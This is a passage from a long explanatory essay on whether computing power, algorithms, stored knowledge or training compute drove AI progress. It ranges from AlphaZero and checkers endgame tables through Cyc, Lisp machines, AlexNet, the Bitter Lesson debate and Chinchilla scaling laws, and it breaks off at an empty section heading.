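Programs that learn their own evaluation function complicate the comparison further. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It combined tree search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone.

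AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. A tree search uses these estimates to find a better move than the network would have chosen by itself. The program plays millions of games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and each game's result. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games for the network to learn from.

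In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8 that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero appears to have made up for this thousandfold disadvantage in speed by evaluating positions better.

But AlphaZero did far more computing for each position. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, which could together perform up to about 370 trillion operations a second. Stockfish's 44 processor cores could execute perhaps a few hundred billion instructions a second, so AlphaZero could perform roughly a thousand times as many elementary operations in the same time. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principle, loses its advantage without such chips. Hippke estimated that on an ordinary processor from the 1990s, it would need about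 twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength.

Search speed also excludes the computation used in training. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's chips for about nine hours to play its 44 million training games, as much chip time as it would use in several thousand long games against Stockfish. At full speed those chips would have performed about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which would have taken Deep Blue around 60 years. AlphaZero was a better algorithm that needed an enormous amount of compute to work, so its victory supports both the algorithm and the hardware explanations.

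### Endgame tables and the solution of checkers

When few pieces remain, a program can replace search with memory. To build an *endgame table*, a computer lists every arrangement of those pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks every position from which a player can reach one of them, and continues backwards until it has the correct result for every position. A program can then play these endings perfectly by looking up each position. In one seven-piece ending, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, a win that no search from the starting position could find.

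Such tables help only at the end of a game, and they grow very quickly as pieces are added. Deep Blue had tables for every position with up to five pieces, but they played no critical role against Kasparov. Tables for seven pieces fill 140 terabytes and add about 50 Elo points, according to Hippke, roughly the gain people once expected from doubling a computer's speed. A table for the whole game would need something like 10^44 entries.

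In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, few enough for them to solve it by combining stored tables with search. They computed tables for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed them to 237 gigabytes. They then searched forward from the start of the game until each line reached a position in the tables.

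The forward search had to examine only about 10^14 positions, or one in five million, because proving that a player can at least draw requires finding just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Even so, the work had begun in 1989 and at times used dozens of computers. The tables made the search far shorter, and because of the search they didn't have to cover the whole game.

### Chess without search

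An endgame table covers only the positions it contains, but a neural network can store knowledge that also applies to new positions. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict them. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining any later moves.

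On the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. It rated all winning positions equally, so it could switch between several ways of winning without completing any of them. The researchers therefore let Stockfish, which does search, choose among the best moves once victory was almost certain. The program would have won less often without that help, so its results did not come entirely "without search".

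The network must have found regularities that apply to many positions, rather than simply memorising the answers. It solved 95.4 per cent of the 10,000 chess puzzles in the main test, though only 1.3 per cent of them began from a position in the training data. It also had too little memory to store all the values. Ruoss and colleagues sorted these into 128 levels, which takes seven bits each, so the values alone would fill more than ten times the network's memory at 32 bits per parameter.

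It is less clear how far those regularities extend. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar network that made legal moves in positions very unlike its training games. It only partly adapted its strategy to Horde, a variant in which one side has a mass of pawns, and to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. General language models seem to depend more on familiarity. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that they played decently in positions like those they probably saw in training, but that their play was brittle elsewhere, although the unfamiliar positions also tended to be tactically harder. Human chess masters likewise lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed randomly.

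Chess programs with good networks still played better when they could search ahead. In a tournament held by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero was rated 2,858 when it simulated 400 lines of play per move. Its rating fell 440 points, to 2,418, when it could not look ahead and used only its network's learned estimate of who was winning. The same restriction lowered AlphaZero's rating by 478 points, from 2,470 to 1,992.

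The transformer still needed a lot of compute. Stockfish would have taken 8,864 days on one processor to produce the training values, and the network performs about a trillion operations per move. Ruoss and colleagues call the network impractical for tournaments that limit computing. They add that Leela networks of comparable size, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better with less computation because their design suits chess.

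### Exchanging training for thinking time in Hex

If training can replace some search, we should be able to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying network size and training length. Then he took trained networks for the largest board and let them search between 1 and 512 positions before each move.

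Training with ten times as much compute allowed a program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. Suppose a program took 10^15 operations to train and uses 1.5 billion for each move. A program trained with 10^16 operations could match it using 100 million per move. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 1.4 billion on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 6.4 million moves. It would be worthwhile for a program that millions of people use, but for a single tournament, training less and searching more would take less compute overall. There is a similar trade-off in language models between training compute and inference compute.

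The exchange has a limit, because a program cannot examine fewer than one position per move. The rate of exchange probably differs between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength rose much less steeply with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's data for Hex.

Playing strength rose smoothly with compute, without the jump Jones had thought might come when a network discovered some key insight. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, and each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones used the same learning algorithm throughout, so these results show how much compute can achieve with a given method, but not how much compute a better method would save.

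### McCarthy's predictions for chess and Go

McCarthy believed that heavy computation shows a lack of understanding. In 2007 he wrote that chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding", and that better understanding would let them reach human level with far less computation. He was right that far less would be enough, since Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 486 needs a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing. But it still examines a few hundred thousand positions per move, which no person does, so its developers made search more efficient without finding the human method.

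Go was McCarthy's stronger example. Programs were still "very bad players", which he blamed on a missing mechanism. A Go player has to divide the position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. He added that people also do this in chess, but chess programs treat the position as a whole and compensate with thousands or millions of times as much computation. Faster hardware did help Go programs. Grace reports a gain of about 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power in the middle of their range, and smaller gains beyond it. But AlphaGo overtook the best human players only after its designers combined search with deep neural networks.

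AlphaGo Zero, the next version, fits his rule even better because it showed that much of the computation in the earlier systems had made up for missing ideas. It learned without human games and ran on four AI chips, yet it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which had used 48. Even without search, its network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015.

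McCarthy, however, wrongly expected that researchers would have to understand the missing mechanism before they could program it. AlphaGo's designers wrote a learning procedure and supplied a great deal of compute, and training produced a way of judging positions that they could not have written down. The rule that heavy computation reveals ignorance was a good predictor of how much more efficient playing programs could become, but it is a poor guide to training, because the programs acquired their skill through heavy computation.

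Programs may still lack part of the mechanism McCarthy described. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program with a tactic that another program had found. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and the program failed to respond in time to a danger that a beginner could have seen.

### What games leave out

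The program's usual opponents never exploited that weakness, so it did not show in the program's rating. Hsu describes a similar case from 1984, when the chess master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 although the two were of comparable strength. An Elo rating measures results against a particular set of opponents, so it may not reflect a serious gap in what a program knows.

Games also remove several difficulties that matter elsewhere. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a program can compute exactly what position will follow from a move, so it can search as far ahead as its speed allows without errors in predicting positions. A program that plans a business trip or a medical treatment has only an uncertain model of what will happen, and searching deeper may just compound the errors.

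AlphaZero could also generate millions of training games using only compute, and each game ended in a clear win or a draw. Few real tasks allow this kind of practice. Where trials are slow or people don't agree on what counts as success, data may be the scarce resource, and faster hardware or a better search would help much less than in chess.

Grace warns that easily measured skills may improve faster than others, particularly when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. McCarthy made a related complaint about chess, which AI researchers liked to compare to the fruit fly in genetics. He thought competition had made them concentrate on winning, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races.

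## Knowledge bases, slow computers and purpose-built machines in the history of AI

Researchers can run an old chess program on a new computer, but they can't rerun the history of AI with faster machines. A rough substitute is to look at periods when one resource changed far more than the others. AI researchers' computers stayed slow for decades and then became much faster, one project spent forty years adding to a store of everyday facts, and companies and governments built machines specially for AI. Methods, data and funding changed at the same time, so these episodes are much harder to interpret than the chess experiments.

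### Thirty years at one MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) again argued for the importance of raw computing power, as he had in 1976. He claimed that AI programs ran at about one MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful over the same period, but AI laboratories bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

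| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | a few million dollars | somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec mainly blamed a lack of money, especially after military funding fell in the 1970s, but also the belief that existing computers were fast enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled that McCarthy, his former adviser, used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

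After 1990 the speed available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and drive vehicles long distances. Robots are the best evidence that slow hardware had held AI back. Moravec (2000) reports in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the Stanford Cart of about 1980 could find its way round obstacles by comparing pictures taken from different angles, but took five hours to cover 30 metres. By 2000 his laboratory had a machine a thousand times faster, on which five hours of calculation would take 18 seconds.

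But a laboratory that bought a faster machine in the 1990s also got more memory. Moravec noted that designers had kept memory roughly in proportion to speed throughout the history of computing, at about a megabyte for each MIPS. The thirty flat years also look less flat when computing power is measured per researcher. By Moravec's 1976 estimate of how much computing power a user loses by sharing a machine, someone with a Sun-3 to themselves in 1986 had about ten times as much as someone sharing a PDP-10 ten years earlier.

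Methods also improved, including in Moravec's laboratory. In the 1980s his group developed a way to combine many unreliable sensor readings into a map that recorded, for each small patch of floor, how strongly the evidence suggested that something was there. A three-dimensional version seemed to need far too much computing until 1992, when the group found ways to reduce the computation a hundredfold. Moravec's desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS that year, and by 2000 he had 1,000 MIPS, a fiftyfold gain. For this task, better programming therefore produced a larger speedup than the next eight years of hardware improvements.

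### Speech recognition before and after 1990

Speech recognition was another of Moravec's examples. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx-II program could transcribe continuous speech from almost any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

Its central method, the *hidden Markov model*, was much older than this hardware. The model treats speech as produced by a hidden sequence of states, such as the successive sounds in a word. From recordings, the program estimates how likely each state is to follow another and what each one usually sounds like. It then searches for the words that best explain new speech. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, James and Janet Baker used this method in a system called DRAGON in 1974.

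Another Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, recognised sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words in 1976. It misinterpreted about 5 per cent of them, although it allowed only a narrow range of sentences. In a 1977 review, Dennis Klatt reported that Harpy needed about 28 million instructions per second of speech, which would have taken a one-MIPS machine about half a minute. Its rival Hearsay-II, in which separate modules for sounds, words and grammar shared provisional results, needed roughly three times as much computing and made more mistakes. Harpy was better organised, and it outperformed Hearsay-II on hardware that Moravec considered hopelessly slow.

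The first Sphinx system could handle an unfamiliar speaker with a large vocabulary, which Harpy could not. Sphinx's designers achieved this in 1987, three years before Moravec's thaw, by training it on recordings of many people. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) credit most of the field's progress to statistical learning, supported by faster computers and large collections of data. All three are well placed to judge, though Baker and Reddy led some of the work they describe.

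Speed mattered more when companies tried to turn these methods into products. Dragon Systems spent 15 years developing its dictation program, NaturallySpeaking. At every stage it aimed for the best recognition that would run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Huang and colleagues say the company succeeded by simplifying algorithms to get more from those machines, rather than by inventing radically better algorithms.

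The economist Robin Hanson also questioned Moravec's claim. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked why, if the speed of a typical researcher's computer determines the pace of progress, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year and 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20. Firing seven-eighths of them would give the others eight times as much computing each, so they would have the necessary speed three years earlier. But those 125 people would have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 would have made. Moravec doubted that a group of only ten could do enough trial and error, however fast their machines. He was again making his more modest argument that speed helps researchers find better algorithms.

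Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples all came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew.

### Expert systems

These researchers took up Feigenbaum's idea that a program's power comes from its specialist knowledge, and at first it worked well. MYCIN, the infectious-disease program whose reasoning procedure PUFF had borrowed, did at least as well as specialists in a test published in 1979. Eight experts judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for each of five Stanford doctors. But no hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use. A consultation meant answering typed questions for about half an hour, and hospitals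 had few computer terminals.

A program called XCON was more successful commercially. From 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check that orders for VAX computers included all the right parts, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But each new product required new rules. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 of them, and engineers had to change roughly half every year. XCON had plenty of knowledge for its task, but it couldn't update that knowledge by itself.

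Expert systems also failed abruptly outside their specialities. The computer scientist Doug Lenat liked to give the example of a skin-disease program that receives a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. The program has no information about what a car is, so it can't detect that the question makes no sense. Lenat concluded that programs needed much more knowledge, especially the kind that everyone takes for granted.

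### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Staff entered such statements in a logical language, and a separate program, the inference engine, combined them to draw conclusions.

Cyc grew to about 30 million rules over 40 years, costing $200 million and taking 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu's *Cyc*. Turing had thought it might take 3,000 person-years to program a machine to play his imitation game. Cyc took about two-thirds of that but came nowhere near playing it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that after 31 years Cyc's makers had declared it ready for wide commercial use. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general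 intelligence, and noted that the company's secrecy made this hard to check.

One test compared Cyc with two programs that had far less stored knowledge. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered 100 new exam questions. The German company Ontoprise started with an empty knowledge base. The Cyc team used its existing one and ended up with about a hundred times as much stored knowledge as either other team. In results published in 2004, all three programs did about as well as a typical student, but Cyc scored slightly lower than the other two. It was also the slowest. After the teams improved their programs, Ontoprise's took nine minutes to answer all the questions and Cyc took about 27 hours.

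The exam was an imperfect test of common sense, since most chemistry questions need very little of it. Cyc also lost marks on multiple-choice questions because it sometimes gave more than one answer. But it had no advantage in the part that required some everyday reasoning, and its extra knowledge seems to have made it slower.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe the cause of the slowness. If a logical language can express everything people say in English, the inference engine runs "much too slowly". Simpler languages are faster but can't express enough. They write that Cyc's developers had found ways round this problem and that Cyc could reason in real time. If they are right, poor organisation was a serious difficulty for Cyc, but one that its engineers could work on.

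The lack of learning was probably a worse problem. Lenat had expected that once people had entered enough facts by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading books. Decades later, people were still writing most of its rules. Language models acquire a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text without anyone writing rules for it. Lenat and Marcus complained in 2023 that ChatGPT correctly stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but also answered that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Later models have no trouble with questions like this.

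However, Lenat could not have taken that approach in 1984, because training OpenAI's GPT-3 would have kept a one-MIPS computer busy for about ten billion years. With the machines of the time, it was reasonable to pay people to type in facts. Cyc's failure is good evidence that a large store of facts is not enough without a way to learn, but the learning method that later worked needed hardware that didn't yet exist.

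### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

Most American AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy designed in 1958. A Lisp program constantly has to check whether an item is a number, a list or something else. Engineers at MIT built computers whose circuits made these checks while performing the calculation, and companies such as Symbolics sold machines of this type for around $100,000 each.

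In benchmarks that Richard Gabriel published in 1985, a Symbolics 3600 ran one small test program in about 0.6 seconds, roughly a third of the time that a VAX-11/780 took. But by the end of the decade ordinary workstations ran Lisp just as well for much less money, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. A threefold gain in speed is too small to be much evidence about whether speed was holding AI back.

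In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages. It eventually cost about $400 million. The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them. They wanted machines that could draw between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second.

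The project's first workstation ran at about 30,000 inferences per second. Its last parallel machines, some with hundreds of processors, passed 100 million in 1992, the lower end of the target. The planners estimated that one inference took at least 100 ordinary instructions, which would make this equivalent to 10,000 MIPS when Moravec's desktop computer ran at 20. Researchers later used a theorem prover from the project to settle several open questions in algebra. But the machines came nowhere near understanding speech or translating freely, and Japanese companies didn't adopt them.

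This was a better test of speed than the Lisp machines, because researchers kept the same general style of reasoning and made it several thousand times faster. The extra speed helped with well-defined logical puzzles but did little for the more ambitious goals. The test was short, though, because the project ended soon after engineers finished the fastest machines, and few people had access to them.

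Special hardware could also be much less useful than its specifications suggested. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer built with AI in mind, with 4,096 small processors in a grid. His program had to keep lining up two different maps, and the processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. He told Hanson that two ordinary workstations would have been cheaper and more convenient. He also said that special-purpose computers for robot vision usually took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose machines offered the same speed for less money.

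### Brain-like chips

*Neuromorphic* chips copy the brain's organisation more closely. Their artificial neurons stay inactive most of the time and send brief pulses, or spikes, when their input is strong enough. Each part of the chip stores its own connection strengths, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory elsewhere. The main aim is to save energy.

Chips modelled on the brain do use little power. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts, far less than a light bulb. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 chips with a total of 1.15 billion neurons. Intel rated it at up to 20 quadrillion operations a second on at most 2,600 watts. About ten of Nvidia's H100 chips would match that speed with 8-bit numbers, but they would use about 7,000 watts.

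Hala Point performs more than enough operations per second to match a human brain by Carlsmith's central estimate, although that estimate assumed more precise arithmetic. But it has far too little memory, with 128 billion connections, about a thousandth of the lower estimate for a brain. It also lacks a program that does what a brain does. The usual way to train a neural network is *backpropagation*, which works out how a tiny change in each connection would affect the error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Hala Point's spikes are all or nothing, so tiny changes often have no effect, and researchers have to use approximations or convert a network already trained in the ordinary way.

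Designers have increasingly fitted these chips to existing algorithms. IBM's NorthPole chip of 2023 kept memory next to the processors but didn't use spikes. It ran an ordinary image-recognition network with about one twenty-fifth of the energy a comparable graphics chip needed. In 2025 researchers ran a specially adapted language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point. They reported up to three times the output of a conventional model on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. Neuromorphic chips have improved efficiency but haven't yet produced an ability that other computers lacked.

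### Graphics chips and AlexNet

The hardware that did transform AI was developed for video games. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, apply the same simple operation to many pixels at once, which also makes them good at multiplying the tables of numbers used in neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two GPUs to train a network later known as AlexNet. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories matched the main object in a photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

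Much of AlexNet's design was decades old. In a *convolutional* network, the same small pattern detector scans every part of the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each location. Kunihiko Fukushima had built such networks by the early 1980s, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Their network had about 10,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and took three days to train on a workstation.

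Other ingredients were more recent. ImageNet, which supplied 1.2 million labelled training pictures for the contest, dated from 2009. The network used a simpler type of artificial neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. In a smaller network, this change cut the training passes needed to reach a given error rate to about a sixth. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off half the neurons in certain layers at each training step, stopped the network from memorising its training pictures.

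The chips made it practical to train AlexNet in five to six days. Training took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, so Moravec's 500-MIPS machine of 1998 would have needed about 30 years and a one-MIPS machine about 16,000. The uncompressed training pictures would have filled about 240 gigabytes, while a workstation of the 1980s had a few megabytes of memory. The slow-run test that McCarthy proposed in 1976 therefore has a different result for learning programs. A researcher in the 1980s could train a small convolutional network on digits but could not have trained AlexNet, however long they waited.

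Memory also limited the design. Each GPU had only three gigabytes, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky split the network across two GPUs. He and his colleagues wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Their method could use more speed, memory and data, but that does not mean speed had been the only thing missing.

### The hardware lottery

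In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argued that the history of neural networks shows why researchers can't judge algorithms separately from machines. She uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well, which suited programs made of logical rules. But they carry out relatively few instructions at a time and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Neural networks needed a huge number of simple multiplications at once, so they looked worse than they were.

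Hooker gives the example of a Google network that learned to recognise cats. In 2012 its designers used 16,000 processor cores. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Judged by the first version alone, the method would have seemed to need too much hardware to be practical.

Hardware can put newer ideas at a disadvantage in the same way. Hooker describes *capsule networks*, which researchers designed to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for multiplying tables of numbers. If they perform worse than conventional networks, the cause could be the design itself or the lack of a suitable chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, because chips designed for transformers could keep researchers from developing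 alternatives, such as models that refine a whole passage at once, even if those would eventually work better.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Suppose method A takes ten days on an ordinary processor and one hour on a GPU, while method B takes two days on either. Which algorithm is better depends on the machine, since B is five times faster on the processor and A is 48 times faster on the GPU.

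But suitable hardware doesn't guarantee that an idea will win. Rule-based AI had hardware designed for it, in Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, and still lost. Hooker mentions the Japanese project among machines poorly suited to neural networks, but it is also evidence that a fashionable approach can fail even with the right chips. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. After AlexNet, chip companies had a good reason to build for neural networks.

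Hooker concedes that it is hard to say whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her theory explains why an idea's failure is weak evidence against it, but we can't use it to identify which failed ideas deserve another chance.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but then progress slows and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes them. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing they get.

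This is advice about which algorithms to write, although people often read it as an argument for hardware over algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters because a method that can't use more computing to improve its results gains only speed from a faster machine. On a machine a thousand times faster, XCON would have checked orders sooner but applied the same rules.

Sutton's examples support his argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue's team spent most of its time before the rematch on hand-written chess knowledge. In the speech competition of the 1970s, which Sutton describes as a win for statistical methods that did much more computation, the most accurate system in 1976 was Harpy. It used less computation than Hearsay-II, and much of its network came from hand-written rules of grammar and pronunciation. Statistical learning took over later. The Fifth Generation machines applied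 an enormous amount of computing to a general search method without producing a breakthrough. Sutton could answer that people had still written the rules by hand, but that would imply that learning matters more than computing power itself.

All of his cases also come from a period when computing became steadily cheaper, and he chose them after seeing who had won. A few such cases are enough to rule out simple claims that one resource is always sufficient. The Fifth Generation is evidence that speed isn't, and Cyc is evidence that stored knowledge isn't. But we can't tell from them how much each resource contributed to AI's progress, because we would need to know how far the same methods would have got on slower machines, or older methods on faster ones.

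The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that deep learning had moved the human work elsewhere without removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, labelled the training images, chose the shape of each network and designed the chips. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all of this, along with the electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, whereas a brain uses 20.

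Later work has weakened one of Brooks's examples. He thought that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image would increase the computing needed for training by many orders of magnitude. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers on images with much less of that knowledge built in. With 1.3 million training images the transformers did worse than convolutional networks, but with 300 million they did slightly better and needed less computing to train. However, people had to collect and label the 300 million images, so the result also supports his point that the human work had moved.

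In December 2025, Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI models, went further than Sutton with what he half-jokingly calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" (Albanie 2025, *Reflections on 2025*). He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision networks before a simpler system with far more training compute overtook them in early 2021. He traces the theory to Moravec's 1976 essay and to the opening claim of the 1998 paper, that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. Albanie argues that if Moravec is right, AI is not approaching a plateau, because much larger computers are due in the next few years.

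His experience is good evidence that scale can beat careful design in a field where both were properly tested. The general claim is weaker, because it is inferred from two things that rose together, and Moravec limited it himself when Hanson pressed him. He said that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances", but that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received, say, 100 trillion operations a second (about a tenth of the speed of a single H100).

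## Experiments that trade size, stored facts and computing steps in neural networks

Neural networks allow better tests than the history of AI does, because researchers can train many of them that differ in only one respect. But an ordinary network uses the same parameters for computation and storage. A *dense* transformer uses every parameter for every token it reads or writes, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. The parameters also hold everything the model has retained from its training text. Doubling their number doubles both the storage and the computation per token, so if the larger model does better, either could be the reason.

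### The scaling law

Researchers usually compare language models by their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of L means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of e^−L on average (a geometric average). Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with a formula:

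L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β come from the fit.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives values for a large public collection of web text: E is 1.87, A is 521, B is 1,488, and α and β are both 0.353. Suppose a laboratory has 5.76 × 10^23 operations to spend, as DeepMind did for its model Gopher. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a larger model has to make do with less data. With these values, the best choice is 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens:

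L = 1.87 + 0.078 + 0.078 = 2.03

The average probability of the correct token is then about 13 per cent, compared with a maximum of about 15 per cent. Unlimited parameters would remove only the second term, leaving a loss of 1.95. Halving both terms would take about 50 times as much compute.

Before 2022, laboratories followed a 2020 analysis from OpenAI, which recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but the training data only 1.8 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake in this recommendation to extrapolation from the early stages of training runs, before the models had finished learning. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. In the worked example, a model four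 times too large has a loss of 2.04, and the laboratory would need nearly twice the compute to make up the difference.

Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant because α and β are nearly equal. With 100 times the compute, a laboratory should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the original constants did not agree with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods for finding the best split between parameters and data.

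The rule also ignores the compute needed to use the model after training. By the same formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match the 70-billion one if it trained on 3.4 trillion tokens. Training would take about 25 per cent more compute, but processing each token in use would take half as much, so the smaller model would save compute overall after processing about two trillion tokens. For this reason, developers often train small models for far longer than the rule suggests. The formula is less reliable for such long training runs, though. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models continue to learn in them, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

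Because N stands for both storage and computation, researchers can't tell from the formula which of them reduces the loss.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers measure storage separately by training models on material whose information content they know exactly. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented facts and found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model would need about 20 billion parameters to store the 5 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister think a person needs.

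*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training networks on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. Networks with up to 7 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so more precise parameters are a poor way to gain storage.

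With ordinary text, models memorised until they were full and then began to learn reusable patterns. Full-size models are well past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. Most of its training must have gone into general patterns, which include procedures as well as facts.

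### Mixture-of-experts models and Engram

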